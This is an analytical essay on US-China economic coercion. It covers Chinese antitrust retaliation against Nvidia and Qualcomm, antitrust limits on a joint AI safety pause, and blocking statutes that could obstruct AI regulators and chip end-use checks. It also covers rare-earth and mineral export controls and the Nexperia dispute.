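The timing of China's actions against Nvidia and Qualcomm suggests that they were retaliation. SAMR, China's market regulator, opened the Nvidia case 7 days after a major American measure and published its finding 3 days after another. In October 2025 it announced a Qualcomm investigation 11 days after the United States extended its controls to subsidiaries of restricted firms. If the United States took such a step every 60 days, a Chinese announcement on a random date would fall within 11 days of the last one about 18% of the time, and three announcements in a row would do so about 0.6% of the time. The true odds of coincidence are higher, because these cases are well known partly for their timing, and both governments tend to act around the same negotiations.

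A government can retaliate with a legally valid case. The Qualcomm investigation concerned its purchase of Autotalks, an Israeli maker of chips that let vehicles communicate. According to SAMR, China's market regulator, it told Qualcomm in March 2024 to submit the deal for review, and Qualcomm replied that it was abandoning the purchase but completed it in June 2025 without notifying anyone. SAMR also said Qualcomm had admitted these facts. This looks like a real violation, though SAMR waited four months to pursue it.

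The case against Nvidia is weaker. Nvidia did supply Chinese customers with worse chips than others could buy, which is hard to reconcile with a promise of equal terms, but American law barred it from selling them the better ones. In 2021 a US appeals court accepted a similar defence from Chinese vitamin C producers. American buyers had sued them for fixing prices, and the producers replied that Chinese law had required it. The court ordered the case dismissed out of respect for China's laws. SAMR's delay also weakens the case against Nvidia. The weaker chips had been on sale in China since 2022, so a regulator concerned only with equal supply could have acted much earlier.

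China's conduct during trade talks is stronger evidence. In April 2025 it opened an antitrust investigation of the American chemical company DuPont as part of its response to new tariffs, and it suspended the case in July, days before a round of talks. It dropped a similar case against Google in September. In July 2025 SAMR also approved the purchase of Ansys by Synopsys, an American supplier of chip-design software, less than two weeks after Washington lifted restrictions on selling such software to China. When competition authorities drop weak cases, the timing doesn't normally follow tariff negotiations. Bohman and colleagues argue that China can leave such investigations open for long periods as "latent threats". That fits the Nvidia case, which remains open despite the promise to end it.

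Retaliation explains less well why China discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips. If China had wanted only to make Washington lift its controls, it would have had little reason to refuse the H20 and H200 once Washington allowed their sale. It may have been holding out for better chips, but a simpler explanation is that it wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers and depend less on the United States. China would probably have had that aim even without the American controls, although they strengthened it.

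The antitrust cases have had little visible success as coercion. Washington relaxed its licensing of the H200 after months of lobbying by Huang, but Nvidia already had reason to lobby because it had lost billions of dollars in sales.

### Could competition law block a safety agreement between AI companies?

Companies can also face antitrust cases over safety measures they agree on among themselves. If the leading AI developers agreed to stop training larger models for six months, or not to release models above a certain capability, a competition lawyer would see rivals agreeing to limit output and slow innovation. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat a plain agreement between competitors to restrict output as illegal without examining its effects. The government can prosecute, and injured customers can sue for three times their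 losses.

A good motive is a weak defence in antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the law doesn't allow competitors to decide that competition itself is harmful. AI developers would be making a very similar argument if they justified a joint pause by saying that racing is dangerous.

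Other forms of cooperation carry less risk. Companies can usually share test methods, warn each other about security flaws and support common technical standards, as long as they don't use these contacts to coordinate prices or release dates. A company can also slow down alone, as Anthropic announced in September 2026, because the Sherman Act's ban on restraining trade applies only to agreements. The law therefore most hinders the joint commitments that would ease a company's fear of falling behind.

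European law is more permissive. The EU also bans agreements that restrict competition, but exempts those that bring benefits, give consumers a fair share of them, restrict no more than necessary and leave enough competition in place. In 1999 the European Commission used this exemption to let nearly all of Europe's washing-machine makers agree to stop producing and importing their least efficient models. A shared refusal to release dangerous models might qualify on similar grounds, although the benefit, a lower risk of disaster, would be much harder to measure than electricity savings. The Commission also has reason to be suspicious of such agreements. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required.

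Existing American antitrust exemptions are poorly suited to a pause. A 1993 law reduces the damages that registered joint research and production ventures can face, but it doesn't cover companies that agree to stop working. The Justice Department can state in advance that it doesn't intend to challenge a plan, but this doesn't prevent private lawsuits. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is more promising because it lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Federal officials used it in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. To use it for AI, an administration would have to want the agreement and justify it on national defence grounds.

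In 2023 Anthropic asked American regulators for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination the law permits. Guidance would help with testing and information sharing, but it couldn't make an illegal pause legal. Congress could do that with a narrow exemption, such as one for limits that a public agency has approved and can end. AI companies could also lobby together for a mandatory limit, since American antitrust law protects joint petitions to the government. If the limit became law, each company would be complying with the law and wouldn't need an agreement with its rivals.

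None of these protections would bind a foreign authority. China's competition law also covers conduct abroad that restricts competition in the Chinese market, and it forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output or the development of new technology. American developers that sell nothing in China might have little to fear, but any of their chip suppliers that joined the agreement would be exposed to enforcement. Even a limit required by law might not protect them, since Nvidia was following US law when SAMR found against it.

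## How do blocking statutes stop firms from obeying foreign rules?

Nvidia got into trouble in China for following American law, although no Chinese law had forbidden it to do so. A blocking statute does forbid firms to obey a foreign rule, and it usually has supporting provisions. Firms must report foreign rules that restrict them, within 30 days in both the EU and China, so that the government knows which measures are doing harm. Domestic courts refuse to enforce foreign judgments based on those rules. Anyone who loses money because a firm obeyed the foreign rule can sue the firm for damages. A firm that would suffer serious harm by disobeying the rule can ask for an exemption.

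The foreign state keeps all its own penalties, so a firm caught between the two laws has to compare them. It will obey the foreign rule if

*expected penalty abroad for disobeying > expected penalty at home for obeying + profit from the forbidden business,*

where an expected penalty is the size of the penalty times the chance of suffering it.

### Total's two investments in Iran

Britain passed the Protection of Trading Interests Act in 1980, mainly to protect British companies from triple damages in American antitrust suits. The Act lets ministers forbid companies to comply with a foreign trade measure or to hand documents to a foreign authority. A British company that has paid triple damages abroad can sue in Britain to recover whatever it paid beyond the plaintiff's actual loss. Britain used the Act in 1982, when the United States tried to stop European firms from supplying a Soviet gas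 pipeline. The United States, which is usually the target of such laws, passed its own in 2012 so it could bar American airlines from paying the EU's carbon charges.

The EU adopted its Blocking Statute in 1996, just after the US Congress authorised penalties on foreign firms that used confiscated property in Cuba or invested in Iranian energy. In 1997 the French oil company Total led a $2 billion investment in Iran's South Pars gas field anyway. The United States waived the sanctions on Total in 1998, and until 2019 it kept suspending the right to sue over Cuban property. The statute probably helped, but the EU had also started a case at the World Trade Organization and promised closer cooperation against Iranian weapons programmes.

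Total faced the same choice again in 2018. It had signed up to develop another part of South Pars when President Trump left the nuclear deal with Iran and restored American sanctions. The EU extended its statute to cover those sanctions that August. Total said that it had spent less than €40 million on the project, that American banks took part in more than 90% of the company's financing, and that it had over $10 billion of capital in the United States. The French bank BNP Paribas had paid $8.9 billion in 2014 for breaking American sanctions, so the threat was credible. Each EU member state sets its own fines for breaking the statute, and Germany's maximum is €500,000. A 1% chance of losing the $10 billion would have meant an expected loss of $100 million, more than a hundred times that fine. Total asked Washington for another waiver and left the project after failing to get one.

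Maersk, Siemens, Daimler and Peugeot's owner, PSA, also stopped or wound down business in Iran. PSA had sold more than 400,000 cars there the year before and none in the United States. The Belgian payment-messaging network SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in November.

Companies can also hide their reasons. Telekom Deutschland cancelled the phone and internet contracts of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank with a branch in Hamburg, shortly after the United States put the bank back under sanctions. Telekom's parent company earned about half its revenue in the United States. In December 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the ban on compliance applies even if no American authority has ordered the firm to do anything. A firm may cancel a contract without giving a reason, but if the evidence suggests that it was obeying the sanctions, it has to prove otherwise. If it can't, a national court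 can reinstate the contract, unless that would cause the firm disproportionate losses. When weighing those losses, the court should consider whether the firm had applied for an exemption, which Telekom had not. The ruling made the statute easier to use in court, but it came three years after most large companies had left Iran.

### China's blocking laws

China's first blocking rules, the Ministry of Commerce's *Rules on Counteracting Unjustified Extra-territorial Application of Foreign Legislation and Other Measures* (2021), have much in common with the European statute. The ministry can order firms to disregard a foreign measure, and it has 30 days to decide on a request for exemption. Firms that disobey the order face a warning and a fine, with no stated maximum. Anyone harmed by their disobedience can sue them, and can also sue anyone who gained from a foreign judgment based on the blocked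 measure. Unlike the European statute, the rules also allow the government to support Chinese firms that lose heavily by disobeying foreign law.

The 2021 rules cover only foreign measures that stop Chinese firms from trading with a third country. They apply to American sanctions on Chinese buyers of Iranian oil, but not to a ban on selling American chips to China, because that restricts trade between the two countries.

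Decree 835 of the State Council, China's cabinet, removed this limit in April 2026. Under Article 6 (Xinhua, *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial*, 2026), the Ministry of Justice considers whether a foreign measure violates international law, whether the foreign state has an appropriate connection to the conduct it regulates, and whether the measure harms China or its citizens. The ministry can then publish a finding against the measure. After that, nobody may carry out the measure or help do so without the ministry's permission, and injured Chinese firms can sue.

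The ministry can also address a prohibition order to a particular firm. A firm that violates one risks fines and restrictions on public contracts, trade, data transfers and travel, according to the law firm CMS's *State Council Decree 835*. Lawyers disagree about whether a firm that has received no such order can be penalised for ignoring the published finding. In CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026), two lawyers at Global Law Office argue that it can be sued but not penalised. Lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, writing in CTILS's *China Continues to Develop its Anti-sanctions Toolkit and Put Them into Action* (2026), think it could also face administrative penalties. The law firm Reed Smith's summary of the decree supports the milder reading, since it ties the penalties to violating a prohibition order or evading China's countermeasures.

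The decree also created a "malicious entity list" for foreigners who promote or take part in an offending measure. China can freeze a listed party's assets, refuse it entry, fine it, and forbid people in China to trade or share data with it. The penalties can extend to organisations that the listed party controls or helps run. The Global Law Office lawyers expect China to use the list mainly against politicians, think tanks, scholars and advisers. CMS thinks multinational companies should also check for listings. China had not publicly listed anyone when CMS reviewed the decree after its second use, in August 2026.

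Decree 834, from the same month, protects supply chains. It lets the authorities act against anyone who illegally collects supply-chain information in China. It also allows the Ministry of Commerce to investigate both foreign governments that discriminate against China and foreign firms that cut off Chinese customers in breach of normal market principles. Under measures the ministry issued in June, its investigators can question people, copy documents and inspect sites, even abroad if the host state doesn't object. A foreign supplier that loses such a case may be barred from trading with China or investing there.

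### The order to disregard American oil sanctions

On 24 April 2026 the United States sanctioned Hengli, one of China's largest private refiners, for processing Iranian oil. It had already sanctioned four other refiners. Four days later the US Treasury warned that foreign banks serving these refiners could also face sanctions, according to CTILS's *Ministry of Commerce Issues Blocking Order Against U.S. SDN Sanctions* (2026). On 2 May China's Ministry of Commerce used its 2021 blocking rules for the first time and forbade compliance with the sanctions on all five refiners.

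The law firm Squire Patton Boggs pointed out that the order does not specify who must obey it. Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) reads it as covering Chinese firms, foreign companies' Chinese subsidiaries and foreigners in China. Trivium China's *China invokes Blocking Rules for first time to combat US sanctions* (2026) argued that Beijing had left itself room to escalate by using the older rules instead of Decree 835, which could have put firms abroad at risk. But the choice may not show restraint, because according to CTILS's *China Upgrades Countermeasure Toolbox* (2026), Decree 835 leaves disputes about trade with third countries to the older rules.

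The order was hardest on Chinese banks. A bank that kept lending to Hengli could lose access to the dollar system, while one that stopped could face a Chinese fine and a lawsuit. Bloomberg Law's *China Asks Banks to Pause New Loans to US-Sanctioned Refiner* (2026) reported within a week that China's financial regulator had advised the largest banks to suspend new loans to the five refiners. The Standard's *China asks banks to pause new loans to US sanctioned refiners* said the advice was verbal and that banks were not to call in existing loans, but added that Reuters could not immediately verify the report. If the report is accurate, one part of the Chinese government forbade banks to comply with the US sanctions while another limited the banks' risk from defying them. A bank that refuses a loan on its regulator's advice can also deny that it is complying with the US sanctions.

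Banks could also avoid the conflict by dealing in yuan, which is harder for American officials to trace, or by applying for an exemption, as Fortune (2026) reported. Chinese refiners that expected to be next set up new companies and separate bank accounts, according to industry sources cited by S&P Global, which suggests they did not expect the order to protect them. According to the CTILS commentary on the order, a firm does not normally violate it by ending a contract that the sanctions have made impossible to carry out. On this reading, the order forbids firms from refusing business they could still have done.

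After visiting China in mid-May, Trump said he was considering lifting the sanctions on the refiners, according to Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026). The order may have contributed to his comment, but the US and China were negotiating over much else at the time. In June, according to the law firm Shin & Kim, a US-Iran memorandum temporarily allowed Iranian oil sales. This made the conflict less urgent.

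### Findings against European investigators

China first used Decree 835 on 15 May. The European Commission was investigating whether Chinese subsidies gave Nuctech, a maker of security scanners, an unfair advantage in Europe, and had reportedly demanded extensive records from banks in China. China's Ministry of Justice found these demands unlawful and forbade anyone to help with them. Xinhua's *China says EU's probe into e-commerce giant JD.com unlawful* (2026) reports that the ministry made a similar finding on 19 August about the EU's investigation of JD.com, an online retailer that wanted to buy the German electronics chain Ceconomy.

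Neither case involved sanctions. Debevoise therefore considers the Nuctech finding the more far-reaching of the two measures in May, and says the same approach could block foreign investigations of mergers, fraud or corruption. CMS describes the JD.com finding more narrowly, saying that China did not dispute the EU's right to review the purchase and that the finding restricts the flow of information from China without stopping the investigation. But the finding does not specify which questions go too far, so JD.com's banks, suppliers and customers have to guess which ones they may answer.

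A foreign authority can penalise a firm for withholding evidence or decide the case on whatever evidence it has. In 2024 an EU court refused to suspend the Commission's demand for Nuctech data held in China, although the company's European subsidiaries argued that Chinese law forbade them to hand it over. American courts have long taken a similar view. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that a French law against giving evidence to foreigners did not stop an American court from ordering a French company to produce it. France has hardly ever enforced that law, so companies have had little to fear from breaking it. In 2019 an American appeals court upheld fines of $50,000 a day on three Chinese banks that had withheld records about North Korean transactions, arguing that they could provide them only through the Chinese government.

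### Are blocking statutes mostly symbolic?

The main reason to doubt that China's blocking rules work is that its firms depend on the dollar. Just before the May order, Fortune (2026) reported that major Chinese companies and banks still complied with American sanctions, despite Beijing's objections, because they relied on the American-dominated financial system. The order did not change that. China had also left its blocking rules unused for five years, and no fine for breaking the order is publicly known.

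Those who take China's version more seriously point to its courts and the size of its market. In February and March 2026, Haiyue, a state-controlled energy company, sued the Chinese subsidiaries of two American banks for about $40 million. The banks had frozen a payment or passed it to the US Treasury under sanctions on Iran. Courts in Beijing and Shanghai accepted the cases, which were still pending when Morrison Foerster described them. In a 2024 case, a Chinese marine engineering firm had a foreign company's ship seized and won a settlement of about 86 million yuan within 39 days, according to Caixin's *Inside China’s Evolving Anti-Sanctions Playbook* (2026).

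Such lawsuits can succeed without changing what firms do. A large American bank would rather pay Haiyue $40 million than break sanctions and risk a penalty like BNP Paribas's. The damages would move the cost of the sanctions from the Chinese customer to the American bank, which might then lobby Washington for relief. Wingtech, the Chinese owner of the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia, made a larger claim in May 2026, when it sued Nexperia and its executives in China for about $1.2 billion over losses it blames on Dutch government restrictions. Nexperia has plants in China, so it cannot easily ignore a Chinese judgment.

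China's economic size also deters the United States from sanctioning its major banks. Free Press Journal's *US Sanctions China, Hong Kong Firms In Fresh Iran Crackdown* reported that a later round of Iran sanctions targeted dozens of people and companies in China and Hong Kong but spared those banks to avoid a wider confrontation. Sanctioning them would disrupt trade and finance far beyond Iran, so the United States had good reason to spare them even without a blocking order.

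On balance, China's laws are more than symbolic, but their force comes more from what China controls than from the ban on compliance. They have done little to make up for a firm's loss of access to dollars, which only the United States can restore. They are probably much stronger where a foreign state needs something in China, such as bank records or access to a factory, because Chinese authorities can physically withhold it. Many AI rules depend on this kind of access.

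### What could these laws do to AI rules?

No publicly known order or finding under these laws has yet concerned an AI safety rule or a check on AI chips. China has also responded to recent American measures without using these laws. In October 2026 the United States told its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, and China's Ministry of Commerce promised "all necessary measures", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). A blocking order would have achieved little, because the rule bound American agencies and Chinese firms had nothing to disobey. In November the United States sanctioned two Chinese firms over Cuba, a case closer to the oil one. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese firms* (2026) reported that the ministry only reserved the right to act.

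China could easily adapt the Nuctech and JD.com findings to a regulator's questions about an AI model. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand documents from developers and evaluate their models. If it asked a Chinese laboratory for training records or safety tests held in China, the Ministry of Justice could call the request excessive and forbid the laboratory to answer. China's Data Security Law already bars firms from giving data stored in China to foreign enforcement agencies without approval. The laboratory would then have to choose between an EU fine and penalties in China, where its staff and computers are. It would probably obey China and, if necessary, leave the European market. If it had already published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, Europeans could keep using the model, but their regulator would know less about its risks.

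States can keep out foreign inspectors even more easily. In August 2026 China suspended periodic factory inspections by American certification bodies in retaliation for American restrictions on Chinese technology and imports, according to *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026), a briefing by the Japanese trade-control organisation CISTEC. Those inspections were for product certification and the suspension was not a blocking order, but China could suspend inspections of data centres in the same way.

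American chip controls rely partly on end-use checks, in which officials visit a buyer to confirm that it has the chips and uses them as promised. In China these visits already need the government's cooperation. Under a policy from October 2022, if a foreign government prevents a check for 60 days, the US Commerce Department can put the buyer on a list of firms it could not verify. After another 60 days, it can move the buyer to its main list of restricted firms. If China forbade these checks, its buyers would therefore lose access to American chips. That threat is weaker now that Beijing discourages firms from buying those chips.

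Remote location checks don't require an inspector to visit, but China could still decide that a data centre helps carry out a foreign measure by letting its chips respond, and order it to block the responses. The American exporter would learn only that the chip had stopped responding. If the exporter then cut off the customer, it might face a lawsuit or an investigation under Decree 834. American law would still matter more to Nvidia, which earns most of its revenue outside China, but it might not to a supplier that earned most of its revenue there.

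If Global Law Office is right about the malicious entity list, China could also use it against the researchers and advisers who design such checks. A listed researcher could no longer travel to China or work with Chinese colleagues. Both governments would then lose technical contacts that would be useful if they ever negotiated joint verification.

An agreement that includes China would avoid much of this conflict. Article 15 of the 2021 rules exempts foreign measures provided for in treaties China is party to, and Article 4 of Decree 835 allows China to settle overlapping claims of jurisdiction by treaty or consultation. A treaty that specified which records inspectors may see and which data centres they may enter would give Chinese firms a legal basis for cooperating. The present arrangement between Washington and Beijing consists of a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, and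 has no such provisions.

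## What happens when a state cuts off supplies?

China can withhold minerals as easily as bank records, and it rarely needs an outright ban. Once the Ministry of Commerce puts a material on its control list, exporters must apply for a licence and name the buyer and the intended use. The ministry has 45 working days, or about nine weeks, to decide. A factory that keeps a month's supply of magnets can run out before the ministry decides.

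Licensing also lets officials approve civilian orders while refusing military ones, or make one country wait longer than another. They also learn from the applications which foreign factories depend on which materials. In a study for a Dutch government research network, Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues conclude that the system is mainly meant to deter and coerce in economic warfare, though it also serves Chinese industrial policy.

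Ordinary licences leave a gap because a Japanese firm can buy Chinese metal for civilian use, turn it into a magnet and sell the magnet to an American arms maker. A state can close the gap by also requiring its licence for the foreign-made magnet. The United States has long had such rules for goods that contain American technology, and China first tried one in October 2025.

### From gallium to rare earths

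China announced export licensing for gallium and germanium on 3 July 2023, three days after the Netherlands published controls on chipmaking machines. China added graphite and antimony over the next 14 months. These rules applied to every country and slowed exports without forbidding them.

The first ban aimed at a single country came on 3 December 2024, the day after the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024) stopped exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and tightened checks on graphite. It also barred sales to American military users of any dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

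In 2025 China's export controls followed American tariffs more closely than they followed American chip rules. China added controls on tungsten and four other metals in February, on the day a new tariff took effect. On 4 April, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, it began to require licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Two of the seven, dysprosium and terbium, keep magnets working at high temperatures, so car motors and missiles need them. The controls also hurt American allies. Chinese magnet exports to Japan and South Korea fell by more than 90% between March and May, according to Just Security's *Asia's Administrative Arms Race*.

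### The American halt on chip-design software

Washington expected a tariff truce in May 2025 to restore the supply of rare earths from China. When China remained slow to issue export licences, Washington imposed a cutoff of its own. Late that month the Commerce Department told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens that they needed licences to sell chip-design software to China, where the three companies had most of the market. Engineers use this software to lay out a chip's transistors and test the design before manufacture. Copies already in China kept working, but customers lost updates and technical support, which they need most when designing for the newest manufacturing processes.

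The two governments met in London in June, and China agreed to speed up its licences. Its magnet exports more than doubled that month from their low in May. The United States dropped the software requirement in early July, about five weeks after imposing it.

The software halt probably helped restart magnet shipments, though tariffs were part of the same talks. China may have regained access to Nvidia's H20 chips as well as the software. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to allow H20 sales again, also in July, to the magnet agreement. If he was right, a mineral shortage led the US to loosen a control on AI chips, although Nvidia had also been lobbying for that change.

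### The rules of October 2025

On 9 October China published six sets of controls covering five more rare earths, the equipment and know-how for processing them, battery materials and synthetic diamond. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) went furthest, requiring companies outside China to get a Chinese licence before exporting certain goods to one another.

The notice covered heat-resistant magnets, parts that contain them, and the metal targets chipmakers use to deposit thin films on wafers. A foreign-made item on this list needed a licence if listed Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1% of its value. A motor assembly worth $500 would have reached that threshold with 50 cents' worth of them. The American rules on foreign goods with American content usually start at 25%. Each seller also had to give the next buyer a declaration stating the rare-earth share and repeating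 the licence requirement, so the obligation would have passed down the supply chain.

The list could have covered much of what factories need to make AI chips, although it did not include the finished chips. The ministry said it would decide case by case on materials for developing or producing logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller, memory chips with at least 256 layers, and the equipment that makes or tests them. It would do the same for materials for research on AI "with potential military uses". It would normally refuse foreign military users, companies on its restricted lists, and subsidiaries in which those companies held 50% or more.

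The newsletter Geopolitechs noted that the chip and AI thresholds were almost identical to those in the American controls. However, the American rules of 2022 set a different threshold for this type of memory, at 128 layers. The 50% test was the same one Washington had adopted ten days earlier. Pillsbury, a law firm, described the notice as China's first attempt to apply its export control law to goods made abroad.

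The 0.1% rule was due to take effect on 1 December, but the ministry suspended all six announcements on 7 November, so China never tested it. Nobody knows how Chinese officials would have traced a few cents' worth of dysprosium through a foreign factory, or how many foreign companies would have obeyed.

### What the truce suspended

In return, the United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries and its port fees on Chinese ships for a year. It also took 10 percentage points off the tariffs it had imposed over fentanyl, according to the White House, and kept a further tariff increase on hold. China promised to restrict fentanyl ingredients and to buy at least 25 million tonnes of American soybeans in each of the next three years.

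Both governments mainly gave up recent measures and kept the older ones. The American limits on advanced chips stayed in place, and so did the April licences for rare earths, which had caused the worst shortages.

| Chinese control | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–2024 | Licences for gallium, germanium, graphite and antimony | In force |
| December 2024 | No dual-use goods for American military users | In force |
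| December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US; stricter graphite checks | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
| February 2025 | Licences for tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium | In force |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets | In force |
| October 2025 | Further rare earths, processing technology, foreign-made goods, battery materials and synthetic diamond | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
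| January 2026 | No dual-use goods for Japanese military users | In force |

The two suspensions end on different dates because China announced them separately. On 9 November 2026, it extended the pause on the October controls by two months (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). The United States did the same for its rule on subsidiaries (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). On 24 November, China extended the suspension of its mineral ban (Wang, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export to US*, 2026).

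That last extension came eight days after Washington had tightened its chip controls again. When Washington tightened them in December 2024, China imposed the mineral ban the next day. This time China left the ban suspended, perhaps because it had more to lose from ending the truce while the two governments were negotiating a longer one.

The truce is still fragile. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in September that China was buying the promised soybeans but falling short on other farm goods, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). The November summit in Shenzhen produced no new agreement on rare earths, tariffs or advanced technology, as EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reported.

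### What the cutoffs cost

The April 2025 licences caused damage within weeks. The European price of dysprosium roughly tripled in a month. Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week in May, Suzuki stopped making its Swift car in Japan, and several European parts makers shut production lines, all for lack of materials worth a few dollars per car. By August, China's magnet exports had returned to about their earlier level, so the worst of the shortage lasted roughly three months.

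Chinese antimony kept reaching the United States through other countries despite China's export ban. Reuters found that American buyers imported about 3,800 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December 2024 and April 2025, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. Neither country was a large producer, and Chinese exports to both had jumped. Rerouting kept factories supplied, but buyers had to pay middlemen and could not count on the next shipment.

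The best-known estimate of lost output is small compared with the alarm over these minerals. The US Geological Survey estimated that a ban on gallium and germanium would cost the American economy $3.4 billion, with around half of the loss in the semiconductor sector, according to Mining.com's *China lifts export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to US*. This is about 0.01% of national income. The agency simulated a complete halt and published the estimate shortly before the actual ban, so the figure doesn't reflect recorded losses. It also leaves out rare earths, shortages of which stopped far more factories.

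High prices and fear of another cutoff brought in new suppliers. In May 2025 the Australian company Lynas produced dysprosium oxide in Malaysia, the first commercial output of a separated heavy rare earth outside China in many years. In July the US Defense Department bought a stake in the American miner MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. These projects will take years to replace much of China's output.

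### Nexperia

Cars need Nexperia's simple chips for airbags, lights and power systems. Nexperia's Chinese owner, Wingtech, had been on the main American restricted list since December 2024, so the American rule of 29 September 2025 on subsidiaries also applied to Nexperia.

The Dutch government took control of Nexperia's major decisions the next day, under a Cold War emergency law. A court in Amsterdam then suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and put Wingtech's voting rights under an administrator. The government denied that it was acting for Washington. But *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination* (Tan, 2026) cites court documents in which Dutch officials told the company it might escape the American restrictions if it removed Zhang.

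In early October China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants and their subcontractors. More than 70% of the company's chips pass through China for assembly, testing or packaging, and carmakers can't switch to other parts until they have certified them as reliable. By the end of the month Volkswagen and Volvo were warning of factory closures, and Honda had cut production in North America.

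China began to ease the ban on 1 November as part of the deal with Washington, and the Dutch government later suspended its order. According to Tan, European carmakers didn't find a way around the shortage until January 2026. China had punished European industry for a Dutch order that was partly a response to an American rule, but China and the United States settled the dispute between themselves.

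But Wingtech did not get Nexperia back, because the court's measures outlasted the government's order. Meanwhile, Nexperia's Dutch headquarters had also stopped sending silicon wafers to its plant in Dongguan, in southern China, saying the plant's managers were not paying for them. Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026) reported that about 70% of Nexperia's shipments had come from that plant.

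Nexperia's Chinese arm looked for wafers in China and was mass-producing chips on them less than 11 months after the cutoff, its top executive told the state-run China Daily (Zhang, 2026, *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban*). The executive was launching new products and had reason to sound confident, but Yicai also found the plant working again.

The two halves of the company are now fighting in court. A Chinese court has frozen 2.14 billion yuan ($318 million) in assets of Nexperia and a Dutch equipment maker while Wingtech pursues its claim for damages in China (China Daily, *Dutch chip firm assets frozen by China court*, 2026). Nexperia accuses Wingtech and three other defendants of building a rival supply chain and wants $2 billion from them (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026).

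### The restrictions on Japan since January 2026

China is currently pressuring Japan over a remark about Taiwan, not over technology rules. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japanese forces could become involved in a war over the island, and Beijing demanded a retraction. In early January it banned dual-use exports for military use in Japan. Beijing did not say which goods it meant, according to Chavez (2026) in *Japan decries Chinese export restrictions that could cripple defenses*, so Japanese buyers had to find out from delayed orders.

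Chinese trade data later showed that exports to Japan of some intermediate forms of tungsten, which Japanese firms make into cutting tools, fell to zero in January and were still at zero in June, according to The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026). China had sent Japan no dysprosium or terbium so far that year, and only about 1% of the previous year's volume of yttrium. Other rare earths kept arriving. The newspaper judged that China was trying to hurt Japan without provoking the United States.

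The pressure grew in June, when China added more Japanese companies to its export control list (The Jakarta Post, *China imposes new export controls, deepening Japan row*, 2026). By July, company filings showed the shortage reaching the wider economy, according to Sugiyama and Suzuki's *Corporate Japan's rare-earth warnings get louder as China keeps the spigot closed* (2026). In October, Japanese officials and traders warned that a lack of yttrium could disrupt car, defence and semiconductor production within months, according to EconoTimes' *China Defends Japan Export Curbs Amid Yttrium Shortage Warning* (2026). Yttrium compounds protect the inside of chip-etching machines, so the shortage threatens some of the Japanese toolmakers whose sales to China the allied controls restrict.

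Japan also asked the United States to help persuade Beijing. A Chinese spokesperson replied that the controls were lawful and aimed to prevent Japan's "remilitarization", according to Global Times' *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions* (2026).

Takaichi had not retracted the remarks when The Straits Times reviewed the dispute in June. Her party had won an election by a large margin a few weeks after the January ban. The ban may have helped by rallying voters, although she was already popular. Business leaders were less firm. The head of Sumitomo Electric, a large buyer of tungsten, said that Japan would have to talk to China if the shortage continued.

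### Do cutoffs change policy?

In September 2010, Japan arrested the captain of a Chinese trawler that had collided with Japanese coastguard ships near disputed islands. Traders soon reported that Chinese rare earths had stopped arriving. China denied ordering an embargo, and some later studies of the trade data found no clear sign of one. Japan released the captain within days of the first reports. China had also detained four Japanese citizens and broken off high-level talks, so the reported halt in shipments was not the only pressure on Japan.

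Shipments resumed about two months later, but Japan spent the following years reducing its dependence on China. It financed Lynas, paid companies to recycle, and supported research into magnets that need less rare earth. China's share of Japan's rare-earth supply fell from 90% in 2010 to 60% in 2023, according to Just Security.

Even this slow progress needed public money. Prices soared until the middle of 2011 and then collapsed. The American miner Molycorp had reopened a Californian mine during the boom and went bankrupt in 2015. Lynas survived partly because its Japanese lenders gave it more time to pay. Private investors have little reason to build a mine or a refinery if they expect the coercing state to lower prices again.

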